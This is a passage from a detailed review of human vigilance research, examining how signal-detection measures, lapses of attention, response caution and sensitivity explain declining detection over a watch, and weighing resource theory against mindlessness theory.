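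In the 2021 simulations, a measure called Az was less affected by the shortage of false alarms. Az is the area under the bowed ROC curve that fits the observed hit and false-alarm rates, assuming bell curves of equal spread. McCarley, Yamani and Gyles calculated it with the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. They also calculated it with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates everyone's sensitivity together and draws extreme individual results towards the rest of the group.

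The log-linear correction can't remove the problem completely, since it also produced the 0.5/201 in the earlier example. If someone makes no false alarms in either block, no formula based only on that person's hits and false alarms can show whether the true false-alarm rate has changed. The error is smaller on the Az scale, though. Converting the example's calculated d′ values to Az gives a fall from 0.985 to 0.974, about a third of the fall in A′.

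A Bayesian model has more data to draw on because it uses the whole group. If a hundred watchers make 12 false alarms in the first block and 4 in the second, the pooled rates are 0.06% and 0.02%. With hits of 60% and 48%, the formula gives a d′ of about 3.5 both times, which is correct. The estimate still depends on those few false alarms and on the watchers being reasonably alike. A model can also have the wrong form. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, for example, reanalysed data from an earlier study and attributed that study's apparent loss of sensitivity to a misspecified model.

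There is a similar debate about tests of memory, in which people judge whether they have seen an item before. Simulations reported in *Stop using d′ and start using da* found that common measures confuse sensitivity with bias in many such tasks. The measure recommended in the title, da, allows the two evidence curves to have different widths. To see why this matters, suppose the non-signal curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the signal curve has a standard deviation of s. If the signal average is m and the cutoff is k, both measured from the non-signal average, then:

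calculated d′ = m/s + k(1 − 1/s)

If s is 1, the cutoff cancels out of the formula, so calculated d′ doesn't depend on caution. If s is 1.25, raising the cutoff by 0.5 increases calculated d′ by 0.1 even though the curves haven't moved. So when signals vary more than non-signals, growing caution can make sensitivity appear to improve and hide a real loss. When non-signals vary more, growing caution can look like a loss of sensitivity. Correcting for the false-alarm floor deals with only one of the ways caution can affect d′.

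### Which earlier findings are still reliable?

The floor creates false declines in sensitivity, so it can't explain studies that found stable sensitivity. This objection therefore casts doubt only on studies that found a decline, not on Broadbent and Gregory's 1965 result or Baddeley and Colquhoun's result with the rows of disks.

The average decline in See and colleagues' meta-analysis is one of the results most vulnerable to this mistake. It combines studies that used different measures, including d′ and A′, and a reader can't tell from the average how many watchers made enough false alarms for a conservative shift to show. Fraulini and colleagues say that watchers in many studies begin with 80% to 90% hits and fewer than 10% false alarms, but that false-alarm range is too wide to settle the matter. A watcher who responds to 5% of 200 non-signals makes ten false alarms, which is enough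 to show the shift. At 0.1%, most watchers would make none.

Evidence for a loss of sensitivity is most doubtful when the signals are easily recognized, especially if the task is short or the researchers relied on A′. The evidence is better for difficult discriminations. *Interactions between Endogenous and Exogenous Attention during Vigilance* (MacLean, Aichele and colleagues, 2009) describes the decrement as a decline in sensitivity when the target is hard to distinguish. Watchers usually make more false alarms in such tasks, so the false-alarm rate has more room to fall. But a very cautious watcher may make almost none even when the discrimination is hard, so the rates still need checking.

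Parasuraman's 1979 experiment with sounds is much harder to dismiss. His listeners rated their confidence, so he could also count doubtful reports, which gave him more false alarms to analyse. To explain his result, a floor on false alarms would also have to have affected only the fast successive group, although caution grew in all four groups. His second experiment, with lights, is more vulnerable to this objection because he collected no ratings.

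The continuous-clock experiments also withstand this criticism. In the group of Jane Mackworth's watchers with the largest drop in hits, each person made too few false alarms for a reliable individual estimate. But the group's false-alarm rate started at 1.4%, which left plenty of room to fall, and was the same at the end. Another group's rate started at 4.8%, well above zero.

Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice experiment avoids this problem because people could not withhold a report. Klein and Feltmate consider it unwarranted to claim that no vigilance task reduces sensitivity, and these older results support their view. They recommend repeating the work of Parasuraman and of See and colleagues with methods that avoid spurious declines in sensitivity. Those methods would also have to account for inattention.

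## How much of the decline comes from moments of inattention?

Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that a watcher sometimes isn't attending to the display at all. Someone who is looking away will miss even a strong signal. To see a faint light, a person has to point their head and eyes at the display, bring both eyes to the same spot and focus them. According to Klein and Feltmate, Jerison and Pickett thought people might make these adjustments voluntarily or involuntarily.

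Detection also declines when people listen for sounds or feel for touches, even though they can hear a sound without facing it. Inattention therefore has to include moments when the stimulus reaches the senses but the person is thinking about something else. For measurement, a lapse is any moment when the response doesn't depend on the stimulus, whether the person has looked away, dozed off or started daydreaming.

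Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched a clock for double jumps while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Over time they detected fewer jumps and responded to the light more slowly. When they responded quickly to the light, they also detected more jumps and made fewer false reports. A shift of the criterion would have moved detections and false reports in the same direction, so something else must also have varied. Lapses in which people did nothing can't be the whole explanation, because they would have reduced false reports too. Perhaps people sometimes responded at random when they weren't attending, or were worse at telling double jumps from single ones when they were drowsy.

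### Four unknowns and two rates

Four things can therefore change during a watch: sensitivity, the criterion, the lapse rate, and the guess rate, which is the probability of reporting a signal during a lapse. An ordinary vigilance task gives only two numbers to work with, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. If φ is the lapse rate, π is the guess rate, and Hₐ and Fₐ are the two rates while the watcher is attending, then:

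H = (1 − φ)·Hₐ + φπ

F = (1 − φ)·Fₐ + φπ

Many combinations of values satisfy both equations. All four watchers in this table would score 65% hits and 5% false alarms.

| Lapse rate | Guess rate | Hits while attending | False alarms while attending | d′ while attending | c while attending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0% | 72% | 5.6% | 2.18 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0% | 81% | 6.3% | 2.42 | 0.32 |
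| 20% | 10% | 79% | 3.8% | 2.58 | 0.49 |

Suppose the watcher began with no lapses and a d′ of 2.49, as in the earlier examples. If the first row is right, they have lost nearly a fifth of their sensitivity. If the last row is right, they have gained a little sensitivity, and the whole decline in hits comes from lapses. Collecting more data wouldn't help us choose between the rows, because a million events with the same two rates would fit all four equally well.

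### What obvious signals reveal

Researchers can separate the four explanations by varying the strength of the stimulus. Suppose the task is to report any pair of dots with a gap wider than a set standard. If a watcher misses a gap that is only slightly too wide, any of the four could be right. But an attentive watcher should report a huge gap almost every time, even if they are cautious or not very good at judging distances, so missing one suggests a lapse. Reporting a gap that is obviously too narrow suggests a guess or a slip of the finger.

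The psychometric function is the curve that results from plotting the share of "yes" responses against the strength of the stimulus. It is usually S-shaped, with few reports at the weak end and many at the strong end. Gyles and colleagues write the probability of a "yes" as:

P(yes) = (1 − φ)·Φ((R − κ)/τ) + φ·π

R is the strength of the stimulus, such as the width of the gap, and κ (kappa) is the cutoff on the same scale. τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the random error in the watcher's impression of R, so a larger τ means lower sensitivity. Φ (capital phi) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point, so it is the inverse of the z used earlier. Lowercase φ is the lapse rate, and π here is the guess rate, not the constant 3.14.

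The first half of the formula is the probability that the watcher is attending, multiplied by the probability that the stimulus then seems to exceed the cutoff. The second half is the probability of a lapse multiplied by the probability of guessing "yes" during one. The table shows what happens to a watcher who starts with κ = 1, τ = 1 and no lapses.

| | R = −2 | R = 0 | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
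| Start of the watch | 0% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| Stricter cutoff (κ = 1.5) | 0% | 7% | 31% | 69% | 99% |
| More error (τ = 1.5) | 2% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 98% |
| 20% lapses, no guesses | 0% | 13% | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 20% lapses, half guessed "yes" | 10% | 23% | 50% | 77% | 90% |

A stricter cutoff shifts the whole curve to the right, and more error makes it less steep. Lapses and guesses set its lower limit, φπ, and its upper limit, 1 − φ(1 − π). At R = 2, a stricter cutoff and lapses without guesses have almost the same effect: the cutoff reduces reports from 84% to 69%, and lapses reduce them to 67%. But at R = 4, the cautious watcher still reports 99% of signals, while the inattentive one reports 80%.

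If an analysis leaves out lapses, they can look like a loss of sensitivity. A curve without lapses through the fourth row's values at R = 0 and R = 2 has a τ of 1.26, although the watcher's true τ is still 1. Outside vigilance research, experimenters often allow for a few lapses in perception tests. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, a 2015 methods paper, assumes a lapse rate of 2%, split evenly between "yes" and "no", which puts the top of the curve at 99%.

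Even when the model includes lapses, a flatter curve doesn't necessarily mean that people see less well, because the average curve also flattens if the cutoff varies during a block. For example, perceptual error with a standard deviation of 1 and a cutoff that varies with a standard deviation of 0.75 would together give a τ of 1.25. Attention may also weaken without disappearing. The model allows only for full attention or none, so a half-attentive watcher would probably look less sensitive rather than more prone to lapses.

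### Dots and arrows

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method with 99 young adults, who spent 20 minutes judging whether the gap between two dots was wider than a standard. The width varied from trial to trial. Their 2020 conference paper on the study, *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, explains that a short block with few signals contains too little data to fit each person's curve separately. They therefore fitted everyone's curves together with a hierarchical model and compared the first four minutes with the last four.

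They found all three changes they were looking for: the cutoff became stricter, sensitivity fell and lapses became more frequent. This fall in sensitivity was better evidence of a real loss than a fall in A′ or in d′ from an easy task, because the model accounted for lapses.

The result didn't hold in a different task. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people who had taken the ANTI-Vea. On about a quarter of the trials in this test, people have to report that an arrow is out of line. On about half, they say which way the middle arrow points, and on the remaining quarter they press any key to stop a timer that suddenly appears.

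In *Executive and arousal vigilance decrement in the context of the attentional networks*, the paper that introduced the test, people in both experiments became more cautious about reporting misaligned arrows. The fall of about 0.02 in A′ mentioned earlier comes from this paper and was not significant. A later and much larger comparison of people tested in the laboratory and online found a highly significant fall in A′. Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed the data from this comparison, and their psychometric curves showed a stricter cutoff and more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity.

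A few lapses can produce a fall in A′ of that size. If a watcher starts with 80% hits and 5% false alarms and then makes no response on 10% of trials, the rates become 72% and 4.5%. A′ drops from 0.93 to 0.91, although the watcher is just as sensitive when attending. The timer trials also suggest inattention. Klein and Feltmate report that people take longer to stop the timer as the test goes on, with more very slow responses, although they have nothing to tell apart and can press any key.

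Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that memory might explain why the two studies disagree about sensitivity. The people watching dots had to remember the standard gap, and their memory of it may have become less precise even if their eyesight didn't. A less precise memory would flatten the curve, just as a drifting cutoff would. The contrast between the two studies resembles Parasuraman's distinction between successive and simultaneous tasks, since the arrows on either side of the middle one probably show where it should be.

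### Later experiments with dots

If memory were the cause, other experiments with the same kind of dot task should also have found a loss of sensitivity. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online with 129 people. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, reported two online experiments with 102 and 192 people and added the guess rate to the comparison. The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes a test with 356 people under conditions meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity, with moving visual noise over the dots and a new pair 40 times a minute.

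These researchers express the strength of their evidence in Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data were ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. A factor below 3 is usually called "anecdotal", 3 to 10 "substantial", 10 to 30 "strong", 30 to 100 "very strong", and above 100 "decisive".

| Study | People | Stricter cutoff | More lapses | Fewer "yes" guesses | Lower sensitivity |
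|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani, 2021 | 99 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues, 2023 | 553 | Yes | Yes | – | No |
| Gyles and colleagues, 2021 | 129 | Strong | Decisive | – | Anecdotal |
| Gyles and colleagues, 2023 | 102 and 192 | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive | No strong evidence either way |
| *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* | 356 | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive evidence against |

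The results for the cutoff and for lapses are the same in every row. The evidence for a loss of sensitivity, however, becomes weaker in the later dot experiments, and the largest of them provides evidence against a loss. This is hard to explain if remembering the standard reduced sensitivity in the first study, because people had to remember a standard in all the dot experiments.

The preprint attributes an earlier study's apparent loss of sensitivity to a misspecified model, which may be a better explanation. That study is presumably McCarley and Yamani's, which used a similar task and did not list guessing among its mechanisms. A model without a guess rate has to treat a "yes" to an obviously narrow gap as an error of perception, so its estimate of sensitivity can change if the number of such responses changes during the watch.

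Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*. They attribute "the largest part" of the decrement to the criterion and lapses, which leaves room for a small contribution from sensitivity despite the title. McCarley and Yamani co-authored both this study and the two papers with Gyles, so much of the agreement comes from one group using closely related tasks and models. The main independent evidence comes from the 553 people who took the ANTI-Vea.

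Decisive evidence that lapses increased doesn't show that they caused most of the missed signals. Reviewing these studies, Gyles and colleagues conclude that stricter cutoffs appear to explain most of the fall in detection. The first equation above shows how much lapses would have to increase to explain most of it instead. If an attentive watcher detects 80% of signals and never guesses "yes" during a lapse, each extra percentage point of lapses lowers the hit rate by 0.8 points. Lapses would have to rise by almost 19 points to bring the hit rate down from 80% to 65%. If the watcher guesses "yes" in half of all lapses, each extra point lowers the hit rate by only 0.3 points, and the same fall would require a 50-point rise in lapses.

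### A watch over columns of numbers

The 2024 experiment with columns of numbers gives an idea of how small the effect can be. Gyles and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were cybersecurity officers and to decide whether four three-digit numbers, each showing the activity on one server, came from normal or malicious activity. Malicious activity, the signal, averaged 510 and normal activity 490, both with a standard deviation of 20.

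Someone who looked at only one number in each column could reach a d′ of 1 at best. Averaging all four perfectly would give a d′ of 2, because the average of four numbers varies half as much as a single number. After a practice session with feedback, in which half the columns were signals, people watched for 12 minutes without feedback. The analysis included 180 of the 200 people recruited online.

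| | First four minutes | Last four minutes | Bayes factor in the text | Bayes factor in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse rate | 5% | 7% | 28.1 for a change | 41.2 for a change |
| Guess rate | 70% | 56% | 3.2 for a change | 3.1 for a change |
| Error in judging the average (τ) | 8.7 | 8.0 | 6.0 for a change | 6.3 for a change |
| Cutoff (κ) | 498.6 | 498.6 | 9.1 against a change | 9.1 against a change |

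The Bayes factors in the text and the figure don't match exactly. The largest discrepancy moves the evidence for more lapses from "strong" to "very strong", which hardly matters. The paper also has two slips in wording. It once gives the pace as 40 trials per second instead of per minute, and its discussion once describes the error as growing, although the results show that it shrank.

Hits fell by about one percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Gyles and colleagues used the model to predict the effect of each change with the others held constant. Better discrimination alone would have raised hits by about 1 point, while the changes in lapses and guesses alone would have lowered them by about 1.4 points. Based on the formula for the top of the curve, the share of unmistakable signals that people failed to report roughly doubled, from 1.5% to 3.1%, but few signals were unmistakable.

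The improvement in discrimination was also slight. Combining people's errors with the variation in the numbers themselves, d′ while attending was about 1.51 at the start and 1.56 at the end. When Gyles and colleagues instead compared the first six minutes with the last six, the Bayes factor for this improvement was 1.1, which is practically no evidence. The evidence for more lapses remained strong, at 13.9. The experiment gives no reason to think that sensitivity declined, but it doesn't establish that sensitivity improved.

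People also didn't become more cautious, unlike those in the dot experiments. Gyles and colleagues point out that participants knew from the instructions that 500 was the boundary between typical normal and malicious activity. They could therefore remember the cutoff as a number instead of having to learn it. With signals in only a fifth of the columns, though, a cutoff of about 512 would have minimized errors. People made false alarms on about 30% of non-signals, so the floor described earlier can't have hidden a change in caution.

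The guess rate is harder to interpret. A person who has stopped paying attention should rarely press the space bar, but according to the model people pressed it in 70% of lapses at first. Some of these "guesses" may have been late answers. People took about 0.8 seconds to respond on average, and the next column appeared after 1.5 seconds. Any response that took longer was counted towards the next column, where it would look unrelated to the numbers on the screen. The estimate is also based on very little data per person, since a lapse rate of 5% means about eight lapses in a four-minute block. The other results barely changed, though, when the guess rate was fixed at zero.

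In another study, people who were occasionally asked what they were thinking about reported being off task 6.09% of the time. The average lapse rate in the numbers task was about 6%. Gyles and colleagues take this as a hint that the model's lapses reflect the same mental state, though the tasks were different and the similarity could be a coincidence. In their tests with simulated data, the model tended to underestimate changes in the lapse rate, so the true increase may have been larger than two or three percentage points.

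### Answering every time

Another way to detect inattention is to require a response to every event. When people respond only to signals, someone who has decided there is no signal looks the same as someone who is daydreaming. If they have to answer "yes" or "no" each time, a missing answer shows that something has gone wrong.

Skinner and Giesbrecht's laboratory has tried both methods with the task in which some images stay on screen longer than others. In the 2025 experiment by Skinner and colleagues, people responded only to the long images. Their d′ fell and their criterion became stricter. In the 2026 experiment by Skinner and colleagues, people had to classify every image. The criterion, c, rose by 0.068 per block of about five minutes, but d′ fell by only 0.022 per block, which was not statistically significant.

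Lapses may therefore have caused some of the apparent loss of sensitivity in 2025. But the experiments also differed in speed. In 2025, ordinary images lasted 0.8 seconds and the long ones, which were the signals, lasted 1.2. One image in ten was a signal, so people saw about 71 images a minute. In 2026 the durations were 1.64 and 2.04 seconds, which reduced the rate to about 36. Because this is a successive task, the faster pace may have reduced sensitivity. Having to answer every time may also have kept people more alert. The 2026 experiment doesn't rule out a modest loss of sensitivity, because a fall in d′ of 0.06 per block would be within its margin of error.

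The responses to long images support Skinner and colleagues' conclusion that unanswered images weren't the main source of the shift in the criterion. People increasingly called long images "short", and unanswered images can't account for those wrong answers. The responses to short images are less clear, because incorrect "long" answers became less common but correct "short" answers stayed level. If people had simply become more cautious, correct answers should have become more common. So, if the rates include unanswered images, the share of short images left unanswered must have risen by about as much as the share called "long" fell.

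A person can also press the "short" key out of habit without looking at the image, because "short" is the right answer nine times out of ten. Such lapses would look like caution, but they would usually reduce calculated d′ as well. In the earlier example of a watcher who ignored 19% of events, c rose by 0.28 and d′ fell by 0.36. In the 2026 experiment, the estimated rise in c was three times the fall in d′, so habitual answers are unlikely to be the main explanation.

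### Short sessions and frequent signals

It is uncertain whether lapses matter as little in a long watch for rare signals. Signals made up 20% of events in the numbers task and in the 2023 dot experiments. They usually make up 2% to 5% in laboratory research, and may be rarer outside the laboratory, according to *The vigilance decrement reflects limitations in effortful attention, not mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003).

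The higher rate makes it possible to fit the model. A four-minute block of the numbers task contained 160 columns and about 32 signals, whereas at a signal rate of 2% each person would have seen about three. But frequent signals may also reduce inattention and caution. Gyles and colleagues mention an experiment with pairs of digits in which no more than 2% of events were signals and hits fell by about 35 percentage points from one six-minute block to the next. The 1984 digit experiments, with signal rates of 10% or less, produced falls of 10 points or more in several conditions. These tasks differed from the numbers task in other ways, so the signal rate may not be the reason, but a decline of one point is not typical.

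The sessions were also short. Gyles and colleagues chose 12 minutes partly because online participants might have abandoned a longer task. Twelve minutes is long enough to produce a decrement, but a lapse rate that rises by two or three points in that time could be much higher after two hours, or it could level off.

Some of the lapses may come from distractions at home that a laboratory can exclude, such as a phone or another browser tab. Online testing is unlikely to explain all the lapses, because the ANTI-Vea data included people tested in a laboratory. It may still have made the estimates of lapses too high for a supervised control room, where someone would notice a watcher reading messages.

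The rule for excluding people from the numbers task could have had the opposite effect. Gyles and colleagues dropped 20 of the 200 participants because their d′ was below 0.25 in at least one of the three blocks. The rule was meant to remove people who had misunderstood or ignored the instructions, but it would also have removed someone who did well for eight minutes and then stopped paying attention. If there were several such people, the analysis left out the largest lapses.

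## Does watching exhaust attention, or does attention drift away?

A rising lapse rate shows that people are inattentive more often late in a watch, but it doesn't explain why. Watching may be hard work that wears them out, or it may be so dull that they stop trying or carry on by routine while thinking about something else. The difference matters because making an effort could improve performance if people have lost interest, but not if their attention is exhausted.

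### Resource theory

Most researchers who favour exhaustion hold some version of resource theory, which Parasuraman and Davies proposed and Joel Warm, William Dember, Gerald Matthews, William Helton and others developed. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes a version in which people have a limited capacity for processing information and allocate it to whatever they are doing. A vigilance task draws on this capacity continuously and leaves no time to restore it, so it runs low and detection falls.

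Helton and Russell (2015) propose that watching depletes executive resources, the capacity people use to direct their own thinking, which they link closely to working memory. On their account, a watcher may be as determined as ever and still detect fewer signals, because this capacity is not willpower. They expect a steeper decline in tasks that demand more of memory. The evidence is mixed, since See and colleagues' meta-analysis found almost the same average loss of sensitivity in successive and simultaneous tasks.

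Questionnaires cast doubt on an older view that vigilance tasks were tedious but easy, and that people did worse because they were under-stimulated. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) describes earlier studies in which people gave vigilance tasks high ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, which rates mental workload from 0 to 100. In other studies, people reported more fatigue, restlessness and headaches as the watch went on.

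Nobody can observe resources directly. If a researcher infers from a fall in detection that resources have run low, it is circular to then explain the fall by the low resources. Gartenberg and colleagues raise a narrower version of this objection, that much of the evidence for a separate memory resource comes from comparing successive tasks with simultaneous ones, which is the difference the resource is supposed to explain. To avoid this circularity, resource theorists need a measure of resources that doesn't depend on how many signals people detect.

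### Blood flow as a measure of resources

Warm's laboratory tried to provide one by measuring blood flow. When part of the brain works harder, it produces more carbon dioxide, which widens the blood vessels and increases the flow. A small ultrasound probe in a headband measures how fast blood moves through the middle cerebral artery on each side of the head, and the watcher can move normally while wearing it. The researchers express this speed as a proportion of the same person's blood speed at rest.

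In the first of these experiments, which David Mayleben and colleagues published in 1998, people watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes. The signal in the simultaneous task was a pair in which one line was slightly taller than the other, and in the successive task it was a pair in which both lines were slightly taller than usual. Detection and blood flow fell together. Another group looked at the same lines for as long with nothing to report, and their blood flow stayed level, so looking at a dull display doesn't by itself reduce blood flow.

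Fraulini and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that blood flow falls more in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones. But Warm and colleagues report that blood flow was higher overall in the successive task, and that it fell over time in parallel with detection. A higher level suggests that the successive task took more mental work, but it doesn't show that people used up their capacity faster.

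A later experiment from the same laboratory tested whether sparing people some of the work would keep blood flow up. For 40 minutes, people watched a simulated air traffic display for planes on a collision course. Three groups heard a voice say "LOOK" to warn them that a signal would appear within the next five updates of the display. The warning was right 100%, 80% or 40% of the time, depending on the group, and a control group had no warning.

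Detection held steady for people whose cue was always right and declined in the other groups. By the end, detection was best with the perfect cue, followed by the 80% cue, the 40% cue and no cue. Blood flow finished in the same order, but only on the right side of the brain and only when the planes were faint. Warm and colleagues had expected the effect on the right side, which other studies had linked to vigilance. They suggested that it didn't appear with the dark, easily visible planes because a task must be challenging enough to produce a measurable change. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

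The cue also told people when a signal was likely. With a perfect cue, one in five of the updates after "LOOK" contained a signal throughout the watch, so the watcher had no reason to become more cautious as time passed. Expectancy theory can therefore explain the steady detection without assuming that the cue saved resources, though it doesn't explain the blood flow.

In another of the laboratory's experiments, people watched flashes or listened to bursts of noise for 40 minutes and reported the unusually short ones. Blood flow fell at a similar rate for both senses, so tired eyes probably didn't cause the fall. Hits and false alarms both fell too, as they would if people grew more cautious or less attentive, so the fall in blood flow isn't specific to a loss of sensitivity.

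Timing is a more serious problem. The laboratory also used a 12-minute task in which people looked for the letter O among ordinary and reversed Ds, with each letter on the screen for only 40 milliseconds. Detection declined, but blood flow and blood oxygen did not. (Fraulini and colleagues cite the same study as showing that oxygen levels decline, the opposite of what Warm and colleagues report.) Warm and colleagues suggest that 12 minutes may be too short for a fall in blood flow to appear. If so, whatever reduces detection starts before the fall in blood flow that is supposed to be a sign of it.

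Even in long watches, a fall in blood flow doesn't show that capacity has run out, because people who had stopped trying might show the same fall. The group with nothing to report doesn't rule this out, because they weren't making an effort that they could then reduce.

The best answer to the charge of circularity is probably a study that measured people before the watch began. Warm and colleagues say that the response of blood flow to a short set of demanding tests, combined with a questionnaire about engagement, predicted how well people later did on a vigilance task. The multiple correlation was 0.36, so the two measures together accounted for about 13% of the differences in performance between people. This prediction isn't circular, because the researchers didn't infer the measures from the performance they were trying to explain. But the questionnaire may account for part of the 13%,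 and the result concerns who does well rather than why everyone gets worse as the watch goes on.

### Mindlessness theory

In 1997 Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues proposed that people stop attending because the task is monotonous and rarely seems to need their attention, not because their attention has run out. The idea came from Tim Shallice's work on a supervisory system in the brain that keeps behaviour under deliberate control. When the same thing keeps happening and signals are far apart, this system loses its influence, and the watcher starts responding by routine.

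They designed a task to encourage this, the Sustained Attention to Response Task, or SART. Digits from 1 to 9 appear one at a time at a steady pace, and the person presses a key for every digit except one, usually 3. Pressing soon becomes automatic, so a person whose mind has wandered should press for the 3 as well. This is called a commission error. In signal detection terms it is a miss, because the 3 is the signal and the person reports it by not pressing.

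Robertson's group found that people who described themselves as absent-minded in everyday life did worse on the SART. Grier and colleagues reply that in an earlier study of an ordinary vigilance task, which Robertson's group hadn't cited, absent-minded people performed as well as others but rated the task as more demanding. Grier and colleagues infer that these people kept up by working harder. The contrast might also mean that the SART and ordinary vigilance tasks measure somewhat different abilities, in which case results from one may not apply to the other.

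Helton and others have long argued that many commission errors come from responding too quickly. People who press faster also make more errors, as they would if they were trading accuracy for speed. Someone who starts to press before finishing reading the digit will sometimes press for a 3 even while paying attention to it.

Responding quickly could produce many errors even without a lapse of attention. Suppose that someone responds so fast that their d′ for telling a 3 from the other digits is only 2. One digit in nine is a 3, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, the best β for withholding is 8, which puts c at 1.04. The person then withholds correctly on 48% of the 3s, presses wrongly on about 52%, and fails to press for about 2% of the other digits. They do this while paying full attention and making as few errors as possible at that speed. People doing the SART typically press wrongly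 on 30% to 50% of the 3s, so a high error rate isn't evidence that their attention has drifted.

Bedi, Russell and Helton extended this argument in 2024 and concluded that perceptual decoupling is unlikely in the SART. In perceptual decoupling, attention turns away from sensory input, so the person sees the digit but barely processes it. Bedi and colleagues had earlier attributed the errors to a bias towards pressing.

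Shelat and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is likely*, replied with evidence that doesn't rely on counting errors. They cite studies from 2008 and 2019 in which lapses during the task went together with poorer memory for what had appeared and a weaker brain response called the P300. This wave of electrical activity peaks roughly 300 milliseconds after an event that matters to the person, and it was smaller during commission errors and mind-wandering.

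Fast pressing alone wouldn't explain why people remember less of what they saw during a lapse, so decoupling probably happens, but that doesn't mean it causes most of the errors. Shelat and Giesbrecht themselves recommend moving away from commission errors as a measure of lapses, which considerably weakens the original evidence for mindlessness theory.

### Is a mindless task less tiring?

Grier and colleagues tested mindlessness theory by comparing an ordinary vigilance task with one designed to be mindless. Sixty-four students acted as quality inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, they saw an image of an electronic part for a fifth of a second. The image was a large dot with a smaller dot on either side. The small dots were equally far from the centre unless the part was damaged, in which case one of them was farther away. One part in 20 was damaged. Half the students pressed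 a key for each damaged part, and the other half pressed a key for each good part and did nothing for each damaged one.

The two groups gave nearly identical workload ratings, towards the upper end of the scale, and their scores for worry, distress and engagement didn't differ significantly. If pressing for almost every part made people mindless, the second group should have found the work less demanding. Thoughts about the task and how well they were doing increased in both groups, by 0.83 of a standard deviation in the ordinary version and 0.69 in the withhold-response version. Grier and colleagues concluded that effort describes vigilance better than mindlessness does.

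The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Half of each group filled in the workload questionnaire and half the stress questionnaire, so each comparison was between two sets of 16 people. A comparison of that size has only an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a full standard deviation, and could easily miss a smaller one. To show that the questionnaires worked, Grier and colleagues also tested people who sorted cards by suit, and their ratings were much lower. But the sorting lasted four minutes and the watching lasted 50, so the length of the work could explain some of the difference.

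A high workload rating is also ambiguous, because keeping one's mind on something boring is unpleasant and takes effort, even for someone who often fails. Worrying about one's performance is also not the same as looking at the parts. Both groups scored low on engagement, which covers alertness, motivation and concentration, as a mindlessness theorist might have predicted. Fraulini and colleagues warn against reading a low engagement score as a deliberate decision to stop trying, since it combines several different feelings. For the same reason, it can't show that people were still trying as hard as they could.

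Detection fell in both versions, but more steeply in the ordinary one, where time on the task accounted for about 10% of the variation in detection, compared with only 1% in the withhold-response version. False alarms averaged 3.0% in the ordinary version and 15.8% in the withhold-response version. Grier and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to a conflict between pressing and not pressing. They doubt that finger fatigue caused them, because no participants complained of it.

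Inattention could also have contributed, because a missing response counts differently in the two versions. Someone who daydreams and does nothing when a damaged part appears scores a miss in the ordinary version but a hit in the withhold-response version. Suppose someone would score 80% hits and 3% false alarms when attending, but daydreams through 13% of parts. In the withhold-response version, these lapses raise hits to about 83% and false alarms to about 16%. The 16% matches the false-alarm rate Grier and colleagues found, and the extra hits would help to hide any decline in detection. However, the false-alarm rate didn't change significantly during the watch, so there is no sign that such lapses became more common.

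In *Signal regularity and the mindlessness model of vigilance*, Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2005) built subtle patterns into the timing of the signals. People picked up on the patterns in both versions of the task, and their expectations improved performance in the ordinary version but harmed it in the withhold-response version. Helton and colleagues argue that mindless people wouldn't have noticed the patterns. This counts against a complete withdrawal of attention, but people can absorb regularities without trying, and someone who daydreams a tenth of the time could still learn them.

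### Faint signals and stray thoughts

If monotony causes the decline, it should be about as steep for faint signals as for bright ones, because watching for either is equally monotonous. Resource theory predicts a steeper decline for faint signals because they take more work to detect. To test this, Helton and Warm (2008), in *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance*, randomly assigned 176 people to signals of high or low salience, meaning how much the signals stood out. After the task, they asked participants how alert they felt and how much they had thought about other things.

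Salience affected both overall performance and the rate of decline. People who reported more thoughts unrelated to the task performed worse overall, but their performance didn't decline faster. Feeling alert and energetic was related to both overall performance and the decline. Helton and Warm concluded that the results supported resource theory's explanation of the decrement and contradicted mindlessness theory.

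However, growing caution could produce the effect of salience without any exhaustion. If everyone's cutoff rises from 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the non-signal average, hits fall only from 98% to 93% for salient signals with a d′ of 3.5, but from 69% to 50% for faint signals with a d′ of 2. The drop is larger for faint signals because more of them lie near the cutoff.

Lapses have the opposite effect. If people start ignoring 10% of events, their hit rate falls by about 10 percentage points for the salient signals and 7 for the faint ones. A steeper decline for faint signals is therefore evidence against an explanation based only on complete lapses, but it doesn't favour exhaustion over caution.

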